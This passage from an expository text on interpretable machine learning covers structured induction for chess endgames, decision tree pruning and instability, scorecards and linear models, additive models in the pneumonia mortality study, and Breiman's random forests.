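Michie's remedy was to divide a problem into parts before learning anything. Alen Shapiro, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, developed this into a method called structured induction. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983), he tested it on two endgames, with the former Scottish champion Danny Kopec supplying examples for the harder one. In that endgame, White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, Black has a king and rook, and it is White's move. The question is whether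 White can win. There are 209,718 legal positions, and White wins about 62%.

Without any structure, the learning program produced a correct tree of 83 nodes from 36 features. Michie called it an endgame theory for Martians and useless as a theory for humans. Structured induction took a longer route to the same classification:

1. The expert looks at a position and says which of its properties he needs to know to judge it. More positions add to the list until it settles.
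2. The expert cannot say how he combines these properties, so the program grows a small tree from classified examples.
3. Some properties on the list are easy to compute from the board. Each of the others becomes a problem of its own, and the process returns to step 1.

Shapiro allowed no more than about seven features in each small tree. The expert ended up naming eight intermediate concepts, and the whole solution consisted of nine trees arranged in four levels. In English, the top tree reads roughly as follows. White wins if it can safely capture the rook. Otherwise White wins unless at least one of these is true:

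- Black can delay the pawn's promotion in a simple way.
- A black piece controls the square where the pawn would become a queen.
- The white king is in stalemate.
- Black has a good delayed skewer threat. (A skewer is an attack on one piece that exposes another behind it when the first moves away.)

The first and last of these are concepts with their own trees. Readers can look up the six-feature tree for a good delayed skewer threat if they don't already know what counts as one.

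Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, counts 122 nodes in the nine trees, so the version that people could read was almost 50% larger than the single tree they could not. As with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the single tree lacked content that people needed to understand it, in this case the names and boundaries of the expert's concepts. This is evidence against using a model's total size to measure how well people can understand it, although a person who reads one small tree at a time never has to deal with all 122 nodes together.

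How well people understood the nine trees is less certain. Michie reports that endgame specialists who questioned the finished system felt they had met a resourceful mind that understood the endgame better than they did. This was only their impression, whereas Michie's own ultra-strong criterion requires a measured gain in performance.

Gaines, however, found the nine trees "fairly difficult to understand". Merging them into one structure and removing the intermediate concepts produced an incomprehensible result. Gaines blamed the tree format and proposed a graph that starts from a default conclusion and lists exceptions to it. For a rook-and-knight problem with 647 cases, the default "safe" covers 613, and one sentence can describe the other 34. Explaining the tree in words would be tedious by comparison.

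Gaines also applied this method directly to the pawn endgame, without the expert's eight concepts. The resulting graph was about as simple as one built from Shapiro's hierarchy, and its upper levels were largely the same. If Gaines is right, a better format can make much of the expert's work in Shapiro's method unnecessary. But the 36 features came from interviews with chess experts, and Gaines judged the graphs' readability personally rather than testing it on chess players.

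Structured induction attracted little academic attention but found commercial users. Michie describes WILLARD, which forecasts severe thunderstorms in the central United States with 30 small rules on about four levels, learned from some 140 examples. In a number of test cases, its forecasts compared favourably with those of the national forecasting centre. EARL, a similar system for faults in large electrical transformers, agreed with its expert in all 30 test cases. Both systems could explain their reasoning on demand. The tests were small and the software came from Michie's own laboratory, but the results do not suggest that arranging the knowledge for human readers made the predictions worse.

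### Pruning, and Quinlan's answer to the chess master

Quinlan accepted Michie's criticism of his tree. In *Simplifying Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) doubted whether a structure that experts cannot understand should count as knowledge, however well it works. He kept the single tree and made it smaller, mostly by pruning, which means replacing a branch with a leaf.

Pruning can also improve predictions. A tree that fits its training data perfectly may have branches that fit only mistakes and coincidences in the data, and those branches will cause errors on new cases. Quinlan and Rivest (1989) illustrate this in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Suppose you have the table of Saturday mornings and a friend has a copy without the last column. You could send the 14 missing answers in 14 bits, one for each yes or no, or you could send the tree and a list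 of any mornings it gets wrong.

Quinlan and Rivest calculate that describing the tree takes 18.2 bits. There are no exceptions, but telling your friend so takes another 5.6 bits, for a total of 23.8. The tree is longer than the answers it summarises, so it is poor evidence of a pattern. Under their method, you would discard it and predict "suitable" every time. If thousands of mornings followed the same tree, sending the tree would easily take fewer bits than sending the answers.

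A program can stop a tree from growing too large in the first place, but this is risky. Aha and Breslow (1998), in *Comparing Simplification Procedures for Decision Trees on an Economics Classification*, point out that two tests may be informative together when neither looks useful alone, in which case the program stops before it reaches the second. The usual solution is to grow a large tree and then cut it back. Quinlan compared four ways of simplifying a finished tree:

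- **Cost-complexity pruning**, which comes from CART, adds a fixed penalty for each leaf to the tree's error. Raising the penalty produces a series of smaller and smaller trees, and a separate check on accuracy decides between them.
- **Reduced-error pruning** uses cases held back from training. As Riddle (1999) sets out the procedure, the program considers replacing each branch with a leaf that predicts the branch's most common outcome. It makes the replacement that most improves accuracy on the held-back cases, and repeats this until any further cut would do harm.
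- **Pessimistic pruning** needs no extra data. It assumes that the training errors are too optimistic and adds half an error for each leaf, so a branch with many leaves has to fit the data much better than a single leaf to survive.
- **Conversion to rules** turns each path into an if-then rule, then removes conditions and whole rules that seem to contribute nothing.

Quinlan's aim was to simplify trees without compromising their accuracy. Quinlan and Rivest later used six of the same datasets, and their results show how far this is possible. They trained on two-thirds of each dataset and tested on the rest. Their method has an adjustable penalty on size, and the table compares its standard setting with a much more lenient one:

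| Dataset | Smaller tree: leaves | Test error | Larger tree: leaves | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 11 | 0.6% | 19 | 0.5% |
| Discordant thyroid tests | 15 | 1.9% | 31 | 1.1% |
| Digits on a faulty display | 83 | 26.9% | 95 | 27.0% |
| Credit applications | 14 | 17.4% | 76 | 17.0% |
| Chess endgame | 15 | 17.9% | 71 | 12.0% |
| Artificial data with errors | 17 | 20.5% | 69 | 13.0% |

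For credit applications, a tree with 14 leaves did almost as well as one with 76. For the chess endgame, the smallest tree made 50% more errors than the largest. But an intermediate setting produced a tree with 35 leaves and an error rate of 11.5%, so half of the large chess tree was unnecessary. These results come from a single split of each dataset, and differences of less than a percentage point may be due to chance.

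The results show that a smaller tree can predict as well as a larger one or better, but that pruning for accuracy can still leave a tree too large for people to read. In the chess endgame, pessimistic pruning left about 63 leaves, with an error of 13.6%. Pruning improves both accuracy and readability only while there are useless branches to remove. Chess positions contain no measurement errors, and with adequate features a large tree can classify every one correctly, as Shapiro's 83-node tree did. Removing branches from such a tree makes it misclassify some positions.

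*An Empirical Comparison of Pruning Methods for Decision Tree Induction* describes pruning as a way to make a tree statistically reliable, and treats making the pruned tree understandable as a separate, later stage. Of the five pruning methods it compares, three, including reduced-error pruning, performed well, and the other two could cause problems.

A decade after Quinlan's work, people still complained about large trees. Aha and Breslow studied commercial programs that used trees to look up similar past cases and explain the results. Several of these programs could not simplify a tree, and many users found the large trees unacceptable.

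### One changed answer, a different tree

Even a small tree can mislead a reader who takes its structure as a fact about the world. Suppose that morning 6 in Quinlan's table had been suitable. Nothing else changes. The gain for outlook is now 0.259, but the gain for humidity rises from 0.151 to 0.371, so humidity becomes the root:

- **Normal humidity:** suitable.
- **High humidity and overcast:** suitable.
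- **High humidity and sunny:** unsuitable.
- **High humidity and rain:** suitable if there is no wind, unsuitable if there is.

The two trees make the same prediction for every possible morning except rainy, windy ones with normal humidity, which is the kind of morning whose outcome changed. But a reader of the first tree might conclude that outlook matters most and that humidity is relevant only on sunny days, while a reader of the second might conclude that humidity matters most and that outlook is relevant only on humid days. The root is the feature that scores best on the training data, so when two features have similar scores, a few cases can change which one is chosen and rearrange everything below it.

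On large datasets, ID3 can produce different final trees from the same training cases, because it starts with a random sample of them. It grows a tree from the sample, tests it on the remaining cases, adds some of the misclassified cases to the sample, and grows a new tree from scratch. Shapiro grew 50 unstructured trees for the pawn endgame, and all 50 were completely correct. Quinlan and Rivest compared their program with one that did not produce the same tree every time, so they had to average the sizes of several trees grown from the same data.

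Each of Shapiro's 50 trees accurately shows how it classifies a position, but there is no particular reason to treat any one of them as the explanation of why White wins. This is acceptable to someone who wants to check a model before using it, because she needs to read only the tree that will make the predictions. It is a more serious problem for someone who hopes to learn about chess, or about a disease, from the order of the tests. Later methods exploited the instability of trees by combining the predictions of many different ones, which left no single tree to read.

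### Tests that a prediction does not need

A path through a tree can include tests that are irrelevant to the prediction at its end, even though the path looks like an explanation of that prediction. For example, on an overcast morning with high humidity, the path through the second weather tree tests humidity and then outlook. A reader would naturally say that the morning is suitable because humidity is high and the sky is overcast, but the tree would make the same prediction if humidity were normal. The overcast sky is enough by itself, and humidity is on the path only because it is the root.

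Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, make this precise. Let κ(*x*) be the model's prediction for a case *x*, and let *v* be the case to explain. A set of features *S* is sufficient if

for every possible case *x*: if *x* has the same value as *v* on every feature in *S*, then κ(*x*) = κ(*v*).

The set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks this guarantee. For the overcast morning, {outlook, humidity} is sufficient but not minimal, while {outlook} is both sufficient and minimal. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example from a published tree about noughts and crosses, with five yes-or-no features. For a case with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, the third and fifth features alone guarantee the prediction.

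A path's redundancy can grow without limit as the number of features increases. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also think that people will seldom spot the unnecessary tests by eye, because doing so requires checking what would happen on other branches. They conclude that if short explanations are the measure of interpretability, decision trees can hardly count as interpretable.

That conclusion depends on its "if" condition. A reader who wants to confirm what the tree predicts for a patient can easily follow a path with redundant tests, but the redundancy can mislead a reader who wants to know which features made the difference. For example, someone told that a redundant feature such as humidity contributed to the prediction may measure it unnecessarily, or expect a drier day to change the prediction.

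A computer can remove the redundancy, and for a decision tree the procedure is simple:

1. Start with all the features on the path.
2. Drop one of them. Look for a leaf with a different prediction that a case could still reach while matching the remaining features.
3. If there is such a leaf, put the feature back. If there is none, leave it out.
4. Do the same for each of the other features.

On the overcast morning, dropping humidity is safe because both "unsuitable" leaves require sun or rain. Dropping outlook as well is unsafe because a sunny morning with high humidity is unsuitable. The procedure therefore keeps only outlook. This takes little computation even for a large tree, because the procedure searches the leaves at most once for each feature on the path. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that programs can compute such explanations efficiently for several kinds of model regarded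 as interpretable, and they see this as a good reason to keep using those models.

This reply gives up some of the original appeal of trees, since the reader now relies on a second program instead of reading the explanation off the model. But a sufficient set of features is guaranteed to produce the same prediction from the tree whatever the values of the other features, and most post hoc explanations lack such a guarantee. Quinlan's conversion to rules lacks it too. His method removes a condition when the training data suggest that it makes no difference, so the shortened rules can give a new case a different prediction from the original tree. However, because the guarantee covers every combination of feature values, a sufficient set may retain a test that matters only for impossible cases, such as a noughts-and-crosses board that no game could produce.

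## Linear models, scorecards and additive models

A rule or a tree sorts cases into groups and gives every case in a group the same prediction. A linear model adds up a contribution from every feature, so many weak pieces of evidence can together amount to strong evidence. Linear models have a reputation for being readable because each feature has a single weight.

### What a coefficient means

Linear regression predicts a number *y* from features *x*₁ to *x*ₚ:

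*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₚ*x*ₚ

The *b*s are called coefficients or weights. The coefficient *b*₁ is the difference in prediction between two cases that differ by one unit on *x*₁ and agree on every other feature. In the flu model, "minus 3 for being vaccinated" means that the prediction for a vaccinated person is 3 lower than for an unvaccinated person in the same age group.

For a yes-or-no outcome, this sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it may not make sense as a probability. Logistic regression avoids the problem by adding up log odds. If *p* is the probability of the outcome, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the model is

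log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₚ*x*ₚ

A total *s* converts back to a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The computer finds the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

A coefficient of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e⁰·⁷, or about 2. The effect on the probability depends on its starting value. Doubling the odds turns a 1% risk into about 2%, but a 50% risk into about 67%.

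Whether a simple formula fits can depend on the scale. In the flu table, vaccination lowers the risk by 3 percentage points in both age groups, so one number describes its effect on risk. But it multiplies the odds by 0.77 among the old and by 0.39 among the young, so a logistic model needs a different coefficient for each group.

### Turning a logistic model into a scorecard

A scorecard is a linear model with the arithmetic made easy. Suppose a lender has fitted a logistic model of the risk that a borrower will default, with *b*₀ = −3.0 and four yes-or-no features (all invented):

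| Characteristic | Coefficient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 1.1 | 3 |
| Debts above half of yearly income | 0.7 | 2 |
| Rents a home | 0.4 | 1 |
| Same employer for five years | −0.7 | −2 |

The points are the coefficients divided by 0.35 and rounded. With this divisor, two points roughly double the odds.

An applicant who missed a payment, rents, has few debts and has worked for the same employer for six years scores 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 points. Her log odds are −3.0 + 2 × 0.35 = −2.3, which corresponds to a risk of 9.1%, compared with 10.0% under the unrounded model. A clerk needs only the points and a short table that converts totals into risks, from about 5% at 0 points to 29% at 6.

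Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. But borrowers who understand such a model can also use it to raise their scores. For example, one of FICO's features is the debt ratio, which a borrower can improve by getting a higher credit limit and spending the same as before. This doesn't make her better able to repay a loan, so if enough people do it, the score predicts repayment less well.

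Doctors use the Pneumonia Severity Index, a scorecard, to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) derived it from the records of 14,199 hospital patients and checked it on more than 38,000 others. The index adds 30 points for blood that is too acidic, 20 for low sodium and 10 for a heart rate of at least 125, according to Merck Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)*. *PSI*, a page in the antibiotics guide Bugs & Drugs, gives a death rate of 0.9% for patients with 71 to 90 points, 9.3% for 91 to 130, and 27% for more than 130.

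Such cut-offs have the same weakness as rules, in that a small change in an input can cause a large change in the score. A heart rate of 124 scores 0 and a heart rate of 125 scores 10, though the difference is medically insignificant.

### Equal weights against expert judgement

How much do the exact weights matter? The psychologist Robyn Dawes tested this by not fitting them at all. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), he put every feature on a common scale, turned each one so that a higher value pointed towards the outcome, and added them up with equal weights. The table shows how closely different predictions correlated with what happened, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

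| Task | Human judges, on average | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| An artificial task about ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

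Equal weights beat the average judge on every task. They also beat fitted weights on three of the four tasks where the two were compared. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in a small sample, and Dawes put the break-even point at 15 or 20 cases per feature. Fitted weights won on the first task, which had 861 patients and 11 features. The grade data covered only 90 students with 10 features each, which is below the break-even point.

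Few individual judges beat the simple models. Only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists did better than equal weights on the first task. In another study, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better. The comparison for professors' ratings is the weakest, because the admissions committee's figure of 0.19 is based on 23 students.

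Dawes's explanation is that experts know which features to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but are bad at combining them. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. The ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a linear model using the doctors' recorded observations did.

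Crude weights work because weighted sums of the same features tend to be correlated even when their weights differ. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated features with the same variance, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.8. But if very different weights predict about equally well, the weights in any one model are poor evidence of which feature matters more.

The ellipse task shows that an additive model can work even when the true formula is not additive. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs and adding the products, yet a sum of the features with equal weights reached 0.97.

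None of this compares linear models with black boxes, so it leaves the trade-off assumption standing. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, do make that comparison, in theory. Suppose the true pattern in every hospital is a linear part, which is the same everywhere, plus a curved part that varies. Write *g*ₛ for the curved part where the model was trained and *g*ₜ for the curved part where doctors use it. A flexible model includes *g*ₛ in its predictions and a linear model leaves it out. If both hospitals have the same mix of patients, then in the new hospital

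squared error of flexible model − squared error of linear model = average of *g*ₛ² − 2 × average of *g*ₛ*g*ₜ

The linear model is therefore more accurate if less than half of the old curved part carries over. For example, if the new curve has the same shape but 40% of the height, the linear model misses by 0.4 of the old curve and the flexible one overshoots by 0.6. Held-back cases from the first hospital can't show this, because the curve does hold there. The result doesn't show how often curves fail to carry over, and Lin and colleagues stress that a linear pattern can fail just as badly in a new place.

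### How reading coefficients misleads

The flu example has already produced a coefficient with the wrong sign: with age missing from the data, vaccination got a weight of +3 points instead of −3. The size of the error follows a simple formula. When a model omits a feature, each remaining coefficient absorbs part of its effect:

coefficient without age = coefficient with age + (effect of age) × (difference in the share of old people)

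Of the vaccinated, 80% are old, compared with 20% of the unvaccinated, so the coefficient is −3 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +3. A reader can make this correction only for recorded features, and there may always be another that nobody recorded.

Including every relevant feature can cause a different problem. Suppose two blood tests both measure how well the kidneys work, and their results, on a common scale, are almost always equal. Then the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1) give nearly identical predictions, and small chance variations in the data determine which weights the fitting procedure produces. A reader who saw (3, −1) would conclude that a bad result on the second test is a good sign.

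The size of a coefficient also depends on units. A weight of 0.03 per year of age is the same as 0.3 per decade, so the feature with the largest coefficient isn't necessarily the most important.

The coefficients of a linear model can be interpreted even when the true relationship is curved, because they describe the best straight-line approximation to it. *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) therefore goes too far in concluding that coefficients have an interpretation only under very strict assumptions, among them a truly linear relationship and little correlation between features. But, as Lin and colleagues point out, the best approximation can change when the mix of cases changes, so a coefficient depends partly on which people are in the dataset.

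Even a stable coefficient with the right sign only describes how outcomes differ between people who differ on a feature. It is not a causal effect, because it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed that feature. This distinction was central to the pneumonia study discussed below.

### Linear models that are no easier to read than a neural network

Lipton argues that whether linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks, as researchers often say, depends on which sense of transparency they mean. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but with thousands of features they are no longer simulatable.

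Lipton also argues that linear models can lose decomposability when they rely on engineered features. A neural network can often work from raw measurements, such as hourly blood pressure readings, and compute useful features from them. A linear model can only add up its weighted inputs, so to perform as well it usually needs features that a person has engineered in advance, such as the slope of the readings over the last six hours divided by their spread. Its weights then apply to quantities that mean little to a doctor. Lipton cites his own earlier work on medical records, in which linear models came close to a neural network only with such features.

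So people may have to choose between understanding the method and understanding the features it uses. Lipton concedes that linear models have the better record in studying the natural world, but knows of no theoretical reason why this must be so.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) gives some theoretical support for considering linear models more interpretable. It ranks kinds of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their predictions, and finds linear models easier than neural networks with several layers. One question is how few yes-or-no features would have to change to reverse a prediction. For a linear model, this can be answered quickly by calculating how far each change would move the total and making the largest changes first. A neural network has no such shortcut, because the effect of one change depends on the others.

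This is a real advantage, but only for someone with a computer and features they understand. Knowing that the smallest change involves an engineered slope is not much use if the slope means nothing to the reader, so Lipton's point about features still holds.

### Additive models: one curve for each feature

A linear model assumes that going from 30 to 40 has the same effect on the total as going from 80 to 90. A generalized additive model (GAM) drops this assumption and keeps the addition:

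*g*(average of *y*) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Each *f* is a curve fitted to the data. The function *g* sets the scale, which for a yes-or-no outcome is usually log odds. If every curve is a straight line, the result is ordinary logistic regression.

A GAM still cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. On the log-odds scale, vaccination in the flu table is an example. The extension called GA2M adds terms for selected pairs:

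*g*(average of *y*) = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

A reader can view each pair as a heat map, with one feature along each side and colour for the risk.

Statisticians traditionally fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used small decision trees instead. In outline, the method works like this:

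1. Start with a flat curve for every feature, so that everyone gets the average prediction.
2. Take one feature and grow a very small tree that uses only that feature to predict the remaining errors. Add a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve.
3. Do the same for the other features in turn, and go round many times.
4. Repeat everything on random resamples of the data and average the results. The spread between resamples gives each curve its error bars.
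5. For GA2M, rank all pairs of features by how well they account for the errors that are left, and add the best few. Tests on held-back training data decide how many.

The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but each tree uses only one feature or one pair of features, so all the trees that use only age add up to a single curve that fits on a page. A random forest has no such summary because it averages many trees that each mix several features.

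In the pneumonia model described below, the age curve, measured in log odds, is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The average patient starts at about −2.2, a risk of 10%. An 86-year-old with a fever above 41.5°C gets roughly +0.35 for age and +1 for temperature. If everything else about her is average, her total is −0.85, a risk of 30%.

### The pneumonia study

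In the mid-1990s a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those in danger and treat the rest at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used records from 78 hospitals covering 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients, with 46 features per patient, and tested them on the other 4,352.

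According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. They did so because a different model, built from readable rules, included the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma in the data did die at a lower rate than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If, to use invented numbers, 25% of them would have died at home and intensive care cut this to 6%, the records would show only the 6%, compared with about 11% for everyone else. A model trained on those records would recommend sending patients with asthma home, without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

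Cooper and colleagues do not mention the asthma rule in their 1997 paper, but they state the assumption it violates. Every patient in their data had been in hospital, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They knew the data were not ideal, and noted that a trial randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical.

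If the rule learner had found the pattern, the neural networks had surely found it too. The project could have dealt with asthma, for example by removing the feature or retraining without those patients, but the researchers worried about what else the networks might have picked up. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care and so looked safe too. Nobody could inspect the networks to find out, so the project went ahead with logistic regression. That model also gave asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

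The project gave up little accuracy on the 14,199 patients, although people often tell this story as one of giving up accuracy for safety. Cooper and colleagues used each model to pick the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those died. Whether they picked 10% or 60% of patients, all eight models had error rates within one percentage point of each other. The lowest rate at each level came from a neural network, a tree-like mixture of logistic models, or plain logistic regression. A percentage point still matters when the errors are deaths. Over repeated splits of the data, among the 30% of patients that a neural network rated safest, 0.9% died, against 1.5% for a method that looks up similar past patients, though that method was not the readable alternative to the network.

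The readable rules were not a small model, either. The rule sets in the 1997 comparison had 204 rules on average.

Caruana and colleagues report a much wider gap on a second dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. The figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), in which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues trained models on 1,601 patients to predict death, severe complications or emergency intensive care. Their full results make the gap look less impressive. Logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases but 0.774 with all 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected features. A set of 35 learned rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the neural network's 0.863. The network's score came from averaging ten networks with 15,104 weights each.

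Cooper and colleagues, however, concluded in 2005 that even small gains in accuracy are worth pursuing. They estimated that following the neural network's advice would cut admissions from 59% of patients to 43% without causing more bad outcomes at home, and save about $1.5 billion a year in American emergency departments. But the estimate assumes that patients whom doctors had admitted would have done equally well at home, an assumption that failed for patients with asthma.

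### What the additive model showed in 2015

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the same 14,199 patients, with the same training and test split. Its 56 terms were a curve for each of the 46 features and heat maps for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features.

The model had an asthma term that lowered the predicted risk. Terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier and more aggressive care. The finding supports the worry about hidden patterns, but it also counts against the original remedy, because the project had chosen readable models so that people could find such problems, and the people who read them missed these two.

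Other curves revealed oddities in the records. The heart rate curve had a strange shape because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. The database stored both normal and missing heart rates as zero, so 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero. The age curve revealed small jumps at 67 and 86, which the model can't explain. The first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second might be an artefact.

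An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Either edit is easy to make, and because each curve averages zero over the training patients, deleting one leaves the average log-odds score unchanged. But the edit may not remove the whole effect, because asthma is correlated with other features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, whose curves may include some of it. Retraining without asthma could make this worse, since the remaining curves would shift to capture more of the effect, just as the vaccination term captured the effect of age in the flu model. An expert who redraws the curve also can't determine from the data how far to raise it, because the data include no patients with asthma who stayed at home.

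Test scores don't help judge the repair. The pattern holds equally in the training and test cases, so correcting it would probably lower the AUC slightly.

The second dataset in the 2015 paper came from a large hospital, and the task was to predict which patients would be back within 30 days of going home. It had 195,901 training patients, 100,823 test patients and 3,956 features. These are the AUCs on both, to three decimal places:

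| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |

The additive models beat logistic regression and random forests on both tasks, and GA2M practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. On this evidence, a model made of readable parts can predict as well as a black box. Later benchmarks have tested additive models on many more datasets.

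However, the comparison includes no neural network, the kind of model the original project had turned down. Caruana and colleagues say that those networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put them level with GA2M or slightly ahead.

Much of GA2M's gain over logistic regression came from the curves it fitted to individual variables. The logistic model used ranges that medical experts chose, such as ages 69 to 72. When Caruana and colleagues gave GA2M the same ranges, its AUC dropped by about 0.01, which was most of its lead. Older spline curves were too smooth to capture the detail and scored close to logistic regression.

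It is less clear whether people can understand these models, because the paper reports the researchers' own readings and no test with doctors. A reader with enough time can study every term in the 56-term model. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting them by how much each contributes to one patient's risk and reading from the top.

They show the top six terms for a patient with a 93% predicted risk of returning. Four of them count hospital stays: ever, in the last year, in the last six months and in the last three months. These counts overlap heavily, so how the model splits their effect may be as arbitrary as with the two kidney tests. Together the six terms add 1.5 to the patient's log odds. But a 93% risk puts the patient's log odds about 5 above the average patient's, so most of the difference comes from terms further down the list.

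## The argument that accurate models must be complex

Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of the CART method for growing readable trees, made the best-known argument for the trade-off assumption. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. He estimated that 98% assumed their data came from a formula of a known type, such as a linear model, and read the fitted coefficients as facts about nature. The other 2% treated the process that produced the data as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman had adopted the second view during thirteen years as a consultant, and he wanted other statisticians to adopt it too.

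His argument about simplicity takes the form of school grades:

1. Single decision trees earn an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.
2. Forests, which combine the votes of many trees, earn an A+ for prediction.
3. Forests earn an F for interpretability, because nobody can untangle how 100 trees arrived at a vote.
4. Accuracy therefore generally requires more complex methods.

Breiman called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better. He added that linear regression, which is fairly easy to interpret, is usually less accurate than a neural network.

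Breiman supports the A+ he gives trees for interpretability with one story. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal trials, grew a large decision tree from Colorado's court records, and explained it to the state's judges on an overhead projector. One split separated District N, where cases took longer, from the rest. On his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had understood one split, with an inventor of the method there to explain it. The chess master who looked at Quinlan's tree of 177 nodes could not make sense of any of it. Breiman's grade is for trees in general, and he does not say how large the trees in his comparison were.

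### How a random forest works

Small changes in the data can rearrange a whole tree, and a random forest puts that instability to use. Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) gives the recipe:

1. Draw a new training set at random from the original cases, putting each case back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the old one. Some cases turn up several times, and about a third never do.
2. Grow a tree on the new set by CART's method, with one change: at each split, pick a few features at random and consider only those.
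3. Let the tree grow to full size, without pruning.
4. Repeat the first three steps, typically 100 times.
5. To classify a new case, run it down every tree and predict the class that gets the most votes.

Voting helps to the extent that the trees make different mistakes. If five trees are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the five trees are identical, the majority is right 80% of the time, like any one of them. Breiman proved a general limit on the error of a very large forest:

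error ≤ *ρ*(1 − *s*²)/*s*²

Here *s* is the strength of the trees, the average margin by which the right answer leads the most popular wrong answer in the vote, and *ρ* is the average correlation between trees, which measures how far their mistakes coincide. If there are two possible answers and on average 80% of the trees vote for the right one, then *s* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the limit is about 1.8*ρ*, so halving the correlation halves the limit. The limit is too loose to predict a real forest's error, but it explains why Breiman picked features at random. On a set of sonar readings with 60 features, he varied the number of features considered at each split from 1 to 50. The trees stopped getting stronger at about four features, but their correlation kept rising. The error fell slightly at first and then rose.

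The individual trees are poor models. On a dataset of printed letters, the average tree in the forest misclassified 19.8% of cases, while the forest misclassified 3.5%. On an artificial problem with ten classes and 1,000 weak features, trees with a 60% error rate combined into a forest with a 2.8% error rate. Someone who read one tree would therefore learn little about why the forest is accurate.

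### Uneven gains on ten datasets

Breiman compared forests with single CART trees on ten datasets. For the smaller ones he held back a random tenth of the cases, repeated this 100 times and averaged the errors. The larger ones came with a separate test set. The last column below gives the share of the single tree's errors that the forest avoided:

| Dataset | Features | Single tree's error | Forest's error | Reduction |
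|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | 9 | 0.062% | 0.007% | 89% |
| Letters | 16 | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 11.2% | 5.5% | 51% |
| Satellite images | 36 | 14.8% | 8.6% | 42% |
| DNA | 60 | 6.2% | 3.9% | 37% |
| Soybean diseases | 35 | 8.6% | 5.7% | 34% |
| Glass | 9 | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
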